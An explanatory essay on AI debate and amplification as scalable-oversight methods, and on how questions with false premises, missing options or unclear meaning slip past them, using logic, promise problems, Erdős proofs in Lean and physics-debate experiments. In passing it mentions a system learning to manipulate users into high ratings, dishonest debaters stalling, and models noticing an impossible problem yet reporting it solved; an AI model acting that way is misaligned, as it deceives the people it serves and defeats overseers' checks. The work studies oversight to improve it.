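# When the Question Itself Is Wrong: False Premises, Missing Options and Misframing in AI Debate and Amplification

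## How debate and amplification turn a question into a verdict

Debate and amplification are two methods of scalable oversight, the field that looks for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, who decides which did better. In amplification, a person splits a question they cannot answer alone into easier ones, has AI assistants answer those, and combines the results. Researchers at OpenAI described both methods in papers published in 2018.

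Debate and amplification both start from a question that someone has already asked, the posed question, and their guarantees concern the answer to that question. But the posed question may rest on a false premise, leave out the best option, have no clear meaning, or miss what the asker needs. Where such a fault could come to light depends on how the two methods work when the question is sound.

### Why overseers want help

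To train a model, developers need some signal of how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a picture. But nobody can immediately judge whether an AI system chose a good economic policy, because the consequences take years to arrive. Developers then use a measurable substitute for the goal, and a system that pursues the substitute hard enough drifts away from the goal itself. For example, a system trained to raise users' reported satisfaction might learn to manipulate people into giving high ratings.

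Overseers already run into this limit. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items of the kind an overseer meets, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a factual claim holds. Committees of three were right on 62.5 per cent of the items, and Anthropic's model Sonnet on 65.3 per cent. The near tie means little, because the team had picked tasks that models still get wrong. The results with AI assistance are more worrying. On items that Sonnet got wrong, unaided committees were right 36.7 per cent of the time, but committees whose members chose from three candidate answers drawn up by Sonnet were right only 20.6 per cent of the time. The comparison is observational and does not establish the cause, but it is consistent with the fear that people who rely on a model's help adopt its mistakes.

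Debate is meant to avoid this by giving the model an opponent. Amplification keeps a person in charge of splitting the question and combining the answers.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, start from the fact that people can often judge an answer they could not have found. Where even judging is too hard, a second system can point out a flaw. The alleged flaw may be hard to judge too, so the first system gets to attack the objection, and so on until the dispute comes down to something a person can check. The simplest version of the game has five steps:

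1. The organisers show both debaters the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), and training pushes each debater to win as often as it can.

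The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick "the agent who said the most useful true thing". Both debaters can be copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go. To save human time, another model can learn to predict the human judge's verdicts and replace the judge in most debates.

Developers use these debates to train the model. After training, they can stop at step 2, so that a user gets an answer without a debate. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, warned the interviewer Daniel Filan against reading too much into any one transcript. A win is evidence for the winning answer only if the loser raised the criticisms that mattered. The hope is that a model trained to win many debates will give correct answers.

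Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. A judge who stopped there would side with Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the asker's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which favors Alaska until Bob adds that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The complete case for a destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints. The debate follows one path through it and leaves out the rest, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's summer temperatures, but if both sides play well, that path is evidence about the whole tree.

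Debaters have little room to change their answers. Suppose Alice had answered Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!" Irving and colleagues would give the win to Bob, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska, even though Hawaii may still be the best of the three. The scheme depends on Alice opening with the best destination, because otherwise she should lose to an opponent who names a better one. Under these rules, an option that nobody has thought of has to be introduced when the debaters state their answers.

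The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep an entire story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw in it. Irving and colleagues hope that, if the claim holds, each debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They treat the claim as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested the method on handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole picture took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one it had to name in advance, the true digit won in 88.9 per cent of cases. That figure dropped to 74.4 per cent when the second debater did not have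 to commit to a digit. The result is encouraging but narrow, because the judge was a program, neither debater could lie about a pixel, and every picture contained a digit, so the question always had a right answer.

### What the PSPACE result covers

The theoretical case for debate comes from the study of how hard problems are for computers. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm, *H*, that takes a statement and returns true or false. "Fast" means polynomial time: the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Now let Alice make a move *x* in favour of a statement *q*, and let Bob make any reply *y*. Alice can win exactly when

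∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, when she has a move that survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another "there is a move" or "for every reply" to the front of the formula. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game can decide every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

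One of their examples is counting the primes below some enormous number, which the judge could never do. Alice states the total, and also the total for the lower half of the range. If the first figure is false, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in the same way, and they repeat this until a single number remains. The judge only has to check some additions and test whether that number is prime. Alice cannot lose if she told the truth at the start.

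The theorem assumes that both sides play optimally with unlimited computing power, and that the judge, who has far less, never errs on the small question left at the end. Irving and colleagues call the argument an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later relaxed the assumption of unlimited computing power. In its version of debate, the side arguing for the correct answer has the advantage even with limited computation.

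Neither result addresses how the question is chosen. Both start from a fixed input that is mathematically guaranteed either to have the disputed property or to lack it. A question with a false premise has no true answer of the kind it asks for, so the results don't help with it unless someone first states the premise as a separate claim and submits that claim for debate.

### What a debater may answer

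In the 2018 game, an answer can be any sentence of moderate length, and the debaters choose for themselves what to defend. This makes it an open debate, unlike an assigned debate, in which the organisers tell each side which answer to argue for. The rules would let Alice answer the holiday question with "You cannot afford to travel this year," and a judge looking for the most useful true statement might well reward her for it. Irving and colleagues do not consider such a case, nor do they discuss ambiguous questions or questions with false premises.

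"AI safety via debate" argues that when a question is too hard, the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and can show that the ignorance is justified. Alice might argue that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare, and Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets. Without the demand for justification, debaters could claim ignorance on every question. Admitting ignorance differs from rejecting a question as faulty and saying how, because a debater who calls a question too hard still accepts its premise.

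Irving and colleagues also let the judge penalise a misleading statement that the opponent has exposed, even if the original question then goes unanswered. They therefore accept that a debate can be useful without producing an answer. But this penalty applies only to what the debaters say, not to the question they are given. Their concern about biased judges is more relevant to false premises. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may never manage to convince the judge that it is false. When the judge also wrote the question, a false premise in it will often be a belief of this kind.

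Someone outside the game supplies the question at step 1 of a debate, before either side has spoken. The organisers do this during training, and the user does it afterwards.

### Amplification

In iterated amplification, a method introduced by Christiano and colleagues, a human expert (*H*) works with the model being trained (*X*). Each round begins when the system draws a question from a prepared set. *H* asks a sub-question that would help answer it, and *X* answers the sub-question. *H* then asks another, which may depend on the first answer. After a set number of sub-questions, *H* answers the original question. The decomposition consists of the sub-questions and the reasoning that connects their answers.

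The system records every such exchange, and a second model, *H′*, learns from the records to imitate how the expert chooses sub-questions and draws conclusions from the replies. *H′* and copies of *X* can then work through many more questions without taking up the expert's time. *X* learns to give the same answers in a single step, and the cycle repeats with the improved *X*.

At the start *X* answers at random, so the team can answer only what *H* can answer unaided. *X* learns those simple answers. With *X*'s help, *H* can then answer slightly harder questions, and *X* learns those answers too, always a little behind the team it imitates. The finished model answers directly and need not follow the decomposition. If *H* noticed something wrong with a question while working on it, *X* will learn to point it out only if *H* mentioned it in the final answer.

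Christiano and colleagues sketch how this might work for someone comparing two designs for a public transit system. The person could ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what risks each carries, then split the cost into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Weighing the answers takes value judgements, which *X* is also supposed to learn. The sketch is open-ended, but it doesn't include the question of whether a third design would be better than both. The closest item is an estimate of what the money would earn elsewhere.

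The experiments were far simpler, using five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. *X* learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues say these results give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

In the toy tasks, the algorithm could decline to answer by returning "?", which it did whenever the replies to its sub-questions were inconsistent or inconclusive. The "?" came with no reason, so an asker could not tell whether the assistant was too weak to answer or the question had no answer.

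In amplification, the top-level question comes from a prepared set of questions. Christiano and colleagues make the system's designer responsible for assembling a suitable set, broad enough to cover the sub-questions too. *H* or its imitator *H′* produces every sub-question.

### HCH, the ideal behind amplification

Christiano describes the ideal with a thought experiment in which a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh is then consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. Christiano calls this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Barnes explained it to Filan using the holiday question again. One copy looks up the price of flights, another the climates and a third the travel restrictions, and each can pass on parts of its own task. The final answer is meant to be what the person would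 say with far more time and help.

Amplification trains a model to approximate this tree, layer by layer, while a debate follows a single path down a similar one. According to Irving and colleagues, the main difference is who looks for the revealing sub-question. A person has to think of it in standard amplification, whereas debate gives an opponent an incentive to find it, which can work even where no human would have found it. In HCH, the posed question is at the top of the tree, and Barnes noted that the copies lower down lack the full context. The copy pricing flights is therefore unlikely to notice that the asker should not be travelling.

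Shi and colleagues (2026) still list debate and amplification among the proposed mechanisms for oversight. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical, but in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report encouraging results from using debate to train a Gemini model on mathematics problems. AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, according to Casper and Mindermann (2026) in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Ordinary users typically review one model's answer, with no opposing debater to challenge it (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026).

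## Telling what is wrong with a question

Suppose a factory has shut down and its manager wants to prevent another shutdown. The controller, the computer that runs the machinery, misread a sensor and switched everything off. The pump and valve were working properly. The manager doesn't know any of this and might put any of four faulty questions to a debate.

The question "Why did the pump fail?" has a false premise, because the pump did not fail. Any cause of failure that a debater names will be wrong, however well it fits the evidence. A debater can answer well by denying the premise and, if possible, explaining that the pump stopped because the controller switched it off.

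The question "Was it the pump or the valve?" leaves out the right option. A good reply is "Neither, it was the controller." Even "Neither" alone would keep the manager from replacing a part that works.

"Is the plant safe?" has no clear meaning without a standard of safety. The building may be safe to enter while the machinery is unsafe to restart, so two engineers who agree on every fact about the plant can give opposite answers. An engineer can reply well by asking which standard the manager has in mind, or by stating one and answering by it: "You can go in, but don't restart anything until someone has repaired the controller."

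"Which cheaper pump should we buy?" may have a good answer, since one of the cheaper pumps could well be the best buy. But the controller caused the shutdown and will cause another, whichever pump we buy. A good reply can name a pump as long as it also explains this.

These faults take different kinds of evidence to detect. Someone has to inspect the factory to learn that the pump never failed, or that the controller was to blame. Reading the question is enough to see that "safe" needs a standard. A debater has to know why the manager is asking to see that a cheaper pump is irrelevant. If the pump had in fact burned out, "Why did the pump fail?" would have been a sound question, and denying its premise would have been a false rejection.

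### Direct answers and presuppositions

Logicians have studied what goes wrong in the questions about the pump and the valve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, Belnap and Steel in 1976 described a direct answer as one that "completely, but just completely, answers the question". A direct answer need not be true. Both "The pump failed because a bearing wore out" and "The pump failed because the motor overheated" are direct answers to the manager's first question.

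Belnap and Steel also defined a question as presupposing a statement if the question can have a true answer only when the statement is true. To test for a premise, we can suppose it is false and check whether the question could still have a true answer. If the pump did not fail, "Why did the pump fail?" has no true direct answer, so the question presupposes that the pump failed.

A corrective answer is a reply that denies a presupposition of the question. Most theorists follow Belnap and Steel in not counting it as a direct answer, so a designer who builds the answer set from a question's direct answers will leave out "The pump did not fail" without having decided to forbid it.

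The encyclopedia's example of a missing option is "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" Read as a request to pick a country, the question presupposes that Jones lives in one of the three. A missing option is therefore often also a false premise, namely that the list is complete. But the same words can be a yes-or-no question, to which "No" is a direct answer. "Was it the pump or the valve?" has the same two readings. Intonation usually makes clear which one a speaker means, but it is lost in writing, so whoever writes the question for a debate should say whether "neither" and "both" are possible answers.

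Some questions leave out options without assuming anything false. "Would it cost less to replace the pump or the valve?" has a true answer even if replacing either would waste money. When a judge has to pick the better answer instead of the true one, every choice becomes this kind of comparison.

Theorists disagree about whether every question has a definite set of direct answers, and nobody could list in advance all the possible answers to an open-ended question like "Why did the pump fail?" The test for presuppositions still works for such questions, because it only requires checking whether any true answer could exist.

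### When "no" is a correct reply

Reducing a question to yes or no would avoid these problems if one of the two answers were always right. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether either is right when a premise is false, as with the sentence "The present King of France is bald," since France has no king.

*On Denoting* (Russell, 1905) analysed "The present King of France is bald" as a claim that there is exactly one present King of France and that he is bald. There is no such king, so the sentence is false. That seems to make "The present King of France is not bald" true, but a list of all the things that are not bald wouldn't include him either. Russell's solution was that this second sentence has two readings. It is false if it means that there is a King of France and he is not bald, but true if it means only that there is no King of France who is bald.

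P. F. Strawson rejected this analysis. *Strawson on Referring*, a set of course notes, explains his view that people can describe a thing truly or falsely only if they have first referred to something. Someone who talks today about the present King of France refers to nobody, so the question of truth or falsity does not arise.

Suppose the manager asks, "Was the pump's failure due to wear?" If Strawson is right, neither "yes" nor "no" is correct, and the reply must reject the question. If Russell is right, "no" is correct, provided it means "It is not the case that the pump failed through wear." But a manager who hears only "no" will probably conclude that the pump failed for some other reason and go looking for it. A debater could truthfully defend "no" and win the debate while the manager still believes that the pump failed.

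Russell later replied to Strawson that how to use the word "false" was "purely a verbal question". Tensmeyer, in *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*, accepts this but thinks the two still disagreed on substance. Ordinary intuition does not settle the matter, because, as PhilPapers' *Presuppositional account of descriptions* notes, many people find Strawson's view plausible for "The King of France is bald" but much less so for "The King of France is sitting in that chair." Human judges may therefore treat two questions differently because of their wording, even when both have the same false premise.

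For yes-or-no questions, a designer doesn't have to resolve the dispute and can instead write out in full what "no" asserts. This doesn't help with "Why did the pump fail?" if the pump didn't fail. Every direct answer is then false on Russell's view and neither true nor false on Strawson's, so a debater who names a cause of the failure cannot be right on either view.

### Promise problems

Computer scientists have a precise way to describe a procedure that works only if the question is in order. Even, Selman and Yacobi (1984), in *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography*, defined a promise problem as a pair of conditions: a promise *Q* and a property *R*. The procedure receives an input *x* and has to determine whether *x* has the property, but only if *x* keeps the promise. A procedure *M* that always halts solves the problem if, for every *x*,

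*Q*(*x*) → (*M*(*x*) = "yes" ↔ *R*(*x*)).

When *Q*(*x*) is false, the whole formula is true whatever *M* does, so it places no requirement on the procedure. Even and colleagues allow the procedure to produce "garbage" in this case.

They had code-breaking in mind. A method that recovers every genuine message has broken the code, even if it returns nonsense for strings that aren't encrypted messages. An eavesdropper can accept this because the intercepted text almost certainly came from a real sender, but the factory manager has no such assurance about the pump.

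Even and colleagues also described all the possible solutions to a promise problem. One answers "yes" only when both *Q* and *R* hold, so it answers "no" to every input that breaks the promise, while another answers "yes" to every such input. Both are correct on every input that keeps the promise. Similarly, two AI systems that have answered every sound question correctly could give the manager opposite answers about the cause of the pump's failure, and testing them on more sound questions would never reveal the difference.

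One of their examples closely resembles "Was it the pump or the valve?" It uses logical formulas, whose variables can each be true or false. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes it true. We are given two formulas, *x* and *y*, with the promise that exactly one is satisfiable, and asked whether it is *x*. Values that make *x* true prove "yes", and values that make *y* true prove "no". Without the promise, the second proof would fail, because both formulas might be satisfiable. A debate over the pump and the valve relies on a similar promise, that one of the two is at fault. Showing that the valve was sound counts against the pump only if that promise holds. If the controller was at fault, even accurate evidence about the valve will push the judge towards a false verdict.

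Checking the promise can be harder than answering the question. If the promise holds, the values that satisfy one of the formulas are a short proof of the right answer. Proving the promise itself also requires showing that no values satisfy the other formula, and no general method of short proof is known for that. Even and colleagues place checking the promise in a class of problems that researchers expect to be harder than satisfiability alone.

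A garbage reply does no harm if a later step catches it. Even and colleagues use a solver for their two-formula problem to find out whether a single formula is satisfiable. Their algorithm fixes the variables one at a time, using the solver at each step to choose which of two shortened formulas to keep. If both are satisfiable, either choice works. If neither is, the reply is garbage, but once all the variables have values, the algorithm evaluates the formula and finds that it is false. The manager can make a similar check by replacing the pump, restarting the factory and seeing whether it keeps running, though this is slower and more expensive.

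Goldreich's *On Promise Problems (a survey in memory of Shimon Even)* covers later uses of the idea, including "gap problems". In a typical gap problem, the promise is that some quantity lies either above one threshold or below a lower one, and the procedure can do anything if the quantity falls in between. The manager could similarly make "Is the plant safe?" clear enough to debate by asking whether the chance of an injury in the coming year is above one in a hundred or below one in ten thousand. Both answers would then have a definite meaning, but if the true figure is one in a thousand, the debate may go either way.

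### What a debate guarantee takes for granted

In a debate with two fixed answers, "the pump" and "the valve", a guarantee could at most ensure that the true answer wins if exactly one of them is true and both debaters play as well as possible. If the fault is in the controller, neither answer is true, so the first condition fails and the guarantee is compatible with any verdict.

The repair is to write the promise out as a separate claim and debate it first. "Either the pump or the valve, but not both, caused the shutdown" is a claim to which exactly one of "yes" and "no" is correct, as long as "no" means only that the claim is not true. The original question is debated only if "yes" wins, with the promise then taken as established. For "Why did the pump fail?", the claim to debate first is "The pump failed." With optimal play, this two-stage procedure gives a correct result whether or not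 the promise holds.

The repair has drawbacks. The manager now depends on two verdicts instead of one, and the claim about the premise may be harder to judge. The new claim can also have presuppositions. "The pump failed" presupposes that the factory has one pump, and Russell's method would make that explicit too, as "there is exactly one pump, and it failed." The biggest drawback is that the repair only covers premises that somebody thought to write down.

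The standard mathematical model of debate shows where the assumption enters. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) set a debate in one of many possible worlds, *w*. The designer chooses the question *q* and the legal answers. The debate then runs much like the 2018 game, with the judge making one check on the world before picking a winner. A function τ(*q*, *a*, *w*) measures how far an answer *a* is from the question's true answer in that world. The debate's error is τ for the winning answer, and Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always brings the error to zero.

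A missing option fits this model quite well. One of the paper's examples is "Which restaurant should I go to?", with τ measuring how dissatisfied the asker would be at each restaurant. If the best restaurant is not among the legal answers, every legal answer has some error, and the best possible debate ends with the least disappointing restaurant on the list. The judge can't detect this loss without knowing τ, because the judge sees only the debate.

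A false premise is harder to handle, because the error is the distance from the true answer, and a question with a false premise has no true answer. Kovařík and Carey suggest that for many questions τ can be 0 for correct answers and 1 for "incorrect or invalid ones". Every proposed cause of the pump's failure then scores 1, the worst possible error, whatever the rules of the debate. If those are the only legal answers, a debate that exposes the manager's mistake gets the same error as one that reinforces it. The model allows a designer to make "The pump did not fail" a legal answer, with an error of 0 in the worlds where it is true, but the designer must already have noticed the premise to do this.

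Kovařík and Carey prove most of their results for a simpler model, feature debate, which removes even that choice. Each question in feature debate asks for the value of a function *f* that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible world, and the error of an answer *a* in world *w* is |*f*(*w*) − *a*|. Every question therefore has a true answer in every world. "Was the pump's failure due to wear?" fits this model if the designer adopts Russell's view and sets *f* to 0 wherever the pump did not fail. On Strawson's view, *f* has no value in those worlds, and the results do not apply.

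They also mention that a judge could be allowed to ignore "suspicious or uninformative debates". This would at least avoid a false verdict, but the manager would learn only that the debate went badly.

### A true answer that doesn't help

The repair does not work on "Which cheaper pump should we buy?" because the question need not contain anything false. Whether it presupposes the false claim that the factory should buy a cheaper pump depends on what "should" means. Even if it does, the manager could ask "Which cheaper pump is the best value?" instead. That question lacks the premise, and its answer is just as useless for preventing shutdowns.

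A designer could still add a claim for debate, such as "A cheaper pump will prevent further shutdowns," and the judge in a good debate would reject it. But that claim comes from the manager's purpose, not from the question. If a different manager asked the same question in order to cut the maintenance budget, the question would be sound and the added claim would be irrelevant. A protocol can catch this fault only if it includes information about what the answer is for.

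In Kovařík and Carey's model, the purpose behind a question can only enter through τ, the measure of an answer's error. If τ is based on value for money, a debate that finds the best cheap pump has no error. If τ is based on the hours of production lost over the following year, every cheaper pump has a large error, which reveals the fault in the question. Someone has to choose the measure before the debate begins, and the debaters can't tell from the question which one the manager would have chosen.

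### A correct proof of the wrong problem

Mathematics offers the clearest real example because answers there can be checked almost perfectly. Lean is a formal language with a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows. But a person or an AI system first has to translate the problem into Lean, and the checker's guarantee covers only the translated statement.

In November 2025 Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for problem 124 in an online collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. Boris Alexeev of Harmonic, who ran the system, believed that the formal statement matched the website's wording. But Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis". Without it, the problem followed from a known result called Brown's criterion, and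 Aristotle found a valid proof of this weaker version within hours. In the discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, which Nguyễn (2025) started, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had asked for someone to confirm that the statement was correct "before everyone goes crazy".

Lean verified the proof correctly, but the question was flawed. According to Tao, nobody had noticed the flaw until Aristotle solved the problem. The answer was surprisingly easy, which suggested that something was wrong with the question.

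Missing conditions can make a hard question trivial, as in Problem 728. It asks for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Both *a* and *b* must be larger than ε*n*, and *a* + *b* must be larger than *n* + *C* log *n*, for given positive constants ε and *C*. If ε is less than 1, setting *a* equal to *n* solves the problem, because both products are then *n*!*b*! and any sufficiently large *b* meets the other conditions. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, records the correction that ε must be small and *a* + *b* must also be less than *n* + *C*′ log *n*, for a second constant *C*′. This rules out setting *a* equal to *n* when *n* is large, because *b* cannot be both larger than ε*n* and smaller than *C*′ log *n*.

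*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a case in which people had to correct the question. A first AI solution settled one version of the problem, but it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that version. Users of the website's forum then agreed on what the problem should be. On January 5, 2026, one of them, Kevin Barreto, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument could be extended to the agreed version, and Aristotle turned the reply into a Lean proof the next day.

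In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on 700 Erdős problems that the website listed as open. Human mathematicians graded the results. Of 200 candidate solutions that they could mark right or wrong, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those addressed the problem Erdős had intended. Some of the other 50 answered the wrong problem because of errors on the website or in Erdős's own papers. More often, the team had not told Aletheia which definitions the website used, and it chose a different, equally valid meaning of a technical term. Feng and colleagues add that formal verification cannot help with this, because a proof checker has no access to what Erdős meant.

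Translation creates further faults. *Formal Conjectures* reports 291 corrected statements that had failed to capture the intended problem. In 252, the original wording was accurate and explicit, and the mistake arose in the translation into Lean. Another 23 came from conventions that the source left unstated, and 16 from errors in the source. These counts include only faults that someone found and fixed, so they are weak evidence of how many remain. A separate audit of 100 statements found at least 14 unfaithful ones, although only three of those made the problem weaker than intended.

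A vague formal question can even let the answer determine what the question means. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example of filling in the blank in "1 / 2 × 2 = ?" in Lean. If the solver writes 1 as a fraction, Lean uses fraction arithmetic, and 1 is correct. If the solver writes 0 as a whole number, Lean rounds 1 / 2 down to 0, and 0 is correct. Specifying the type of number beforehand prevents this. A debater arguing about whether the plant is safe can likewise choose a standard that suits their answer, unless the manager has already set one.

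The collection's maintainers regularly use AI provers to try to prove and disprove its statements, and find that the successes mostly reveal mistranslations. In *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, Alexeev and Mixon (2025) found that the existing Lean version of another Erdős problem, number 707, accidentally allowed a quantity to be zero. ChatGPT wrote their entire Lean proof, but they checked the statement themselves and proved several extra facts solely to confirm that the translation was right.

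## Checking the question before the protocol runs

Catching a faulty question takes the least effort before anyone argues about its answer. Either a person or an AI system can do the checking. Researchers have some evidence on both, though they collected most of it for other purposes.

### Physics problems with more than one right answer

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate using people instead of AI systems. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued about it in front of a judge who did not. One honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse answer. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes' reading. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky puzzles. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large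 air bubble melts.

Such an experiment needs problems with one right answer, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the judge is right. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, lists this among six properties the team wanted. They also wanted problems that the debaters could reliably answer and the experimenters understood fairly well. Several promising problems still turned out to be underspecified, which the team discovered when they were constructing arguments for the dishonest side and noticed a reasonable case for a different answer. They hoped to fix many of these problems by changing the setup.

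People who knew the subject had read these problems and thought them promising, but readers who know what a problem is supposed to mean tend to fill in its gaps without noticing. Someone who has to defend "the water level falls" looks for a reading of the problem in which it does. Attempts to prove and disprove Google DeepMind's Lean conjectures expose mistranslations in much the same way.

A designer can copy this by drafting, before the debate, the best case for each answer the debaters may defend and for one answer that isn't on the list. A strong case for the supposedly wrong answer may only mean that the problem is hard, which is a reason to debate it. But if the case depends on reading the wording differently, the question needs rewriting. If the cases are all weak, the right answer may be missing from the list. For example, if nobody can build a decent case that the pump or the valve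 is at fault, the controller is worth checking. This advice extrapolates from a handful of physics problems, and the team did not measure how many faults in the questions they missed.

The selection also ruled out some sound questions. One was about the odd behaviour of slinkies, the coiled spring toys. Videos show what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily explain why, so the team decided to avoid such questions.

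### Someone to rule on what the question means

By December 2020 the team had added a "question-definer", a person the debaters could ask what the problem meant. The definer's answers counted as correct. The definer saw the questions about the wording but not the debate, and read other problems from the same set to get a sense of the usual simplifications, but did not see the answer to the problem under debate. The definer was supposed to know about as much physics as a judge.

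These restrictions make sense because a definer who followed the debate might choose the reading that suited the more convincing debater, and one who knew the answer could work backwards to a reading that made it correct. The team considered writing longer explanations of each problem but expected some ambiguity to remain. They did not want debates to be decided by disputes over definitions, which they regarded as mostly an artefact of the experiment.

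An outside ruling also makes stalling harder. In the team's early, unstructured debates, dishonest debaters sometimes pretended to misunderstand a question or complained that it was too vague to answer. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest side asked what would happen if the ice varied in density. The dishonest side stalled by asking what "varying" meant, and also added a new question.

Cross-examination, which the team had already introduced, deals with ambiguity in what a debater says. A debater can question an earlier copy of the opponent and hold the opponent to the answers. The definer deals with ambiguity in the question itself, because nobody in the debate wrote the question and so there is no copy of its author to examine.

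The factory manager would make a good definer for "Is the plant safe?" and would have an advantage over the definer in the experiment, because the manager knows what the answer is for. If a debater asks whether "safe" means safe to enter or safe to restart, the manager can say which. A definer is much less useful for "Why did the pump fail?", because confirming that the question assumes the pump failed doesn't establish that it did. The definer also can only answer when asked, and two debaters who misread a question in the same way won't ask.

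In these experiments, the debaters encountered the faulty questions, but the judges were not supposed to. This was a sensible way to test whether honest debaters beat dishonest ones, but it doesn't show how a judge would handle a faulty question that slipped through. The instructions might have made things worse. They told judges to accept anything both debaters agreed on, so a false premise that neither debater challenged would have counted as a fact.

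### How well models notice faults unaided

A company that trains a model on thousands of debates cannot have an expert prepare both sides of each one, but it can have a model screen the questions. Several recent benchmarks measure how well models do this screening, but they test a model answering alone, so applying their results to debate is an inference.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was sound. In the other, they changed a value or an assumption to make the situation physically impossible, and two independent solvers confirmed that it was. The prompt did not warn that problems might be flawed, but each reply had to give a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent models rejected the impossible version in 78 of 90 replies, or about 87 per cent.

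That result is good, but the test conditions were favourable. A model can find the contradiction in a mechanics problem by working through the physics, but "Why did the pump fail?" gives it nothing to calculate. As the paper's title indicates, a model could also notice that a problem was impossible and still report it as solved. A protocol that reads only the status or the final answer would miss what the model had noticed, just as amplification loses any doubt that the human expert leaves out of the final answer.

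Yang and Wang later retested four models from one provider, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the sound ones.

The same trade-off is much more severe in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), which uses CREPE, an older collection of questions with and without false premises. When the prompt only asked for an answer, the model contested none of the false premises. With an added instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it contested 74 per cent of them, but also 57 per cent of the sound questions. In one case it wrongly denied that Neosporin is an antibiotic. The instruction made the model more likely to object but did not help it tell which questions had false premises. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, contested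 slightly more of the sound questions than of the faulty ones.

The same study got better results with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The instruction to look for false assumptions was added only to the 35 per cent of questions that the probe rated most suspicious. The model then contested fewer false premises, but the number of sound questions it contested fell much further.

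How far to trust an objection also depends on how common faulty questions are. Suppose a share *p* of all questions is faulty, and a check objects to a share *h* of the faulty questions and a share *f* of the sound ones. The share of its objections that are justified is then

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The last column of the table applies this formula to the study's figures, supposing that one question in ten is faulty.

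| Questions that came with the instruction | Faulty questions contested | Sound questions contested | Objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, all questions | 74% | 57% | 13% |
| First model, a random 35% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| First model, 35% chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all questions | 76% | 78% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 35% chosen by the probe | 41% | 16% | 22% |

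Even with the probe, about three objections in four would be false rejections. A designer should therefore use a screen like this to find premises to debate before the main question, rather than to reject questions, because a model that objects can state a premise the designer missed. A false alarm would then add a debate instead of leaving a sound question unanswered. Out of 1,000 questions, 100 of them faulty, the first model with the probe would call for 168 extra debates and catch 42 of the faulty questions. Without the probe, it would catch 74 but call for 587 extra debates.

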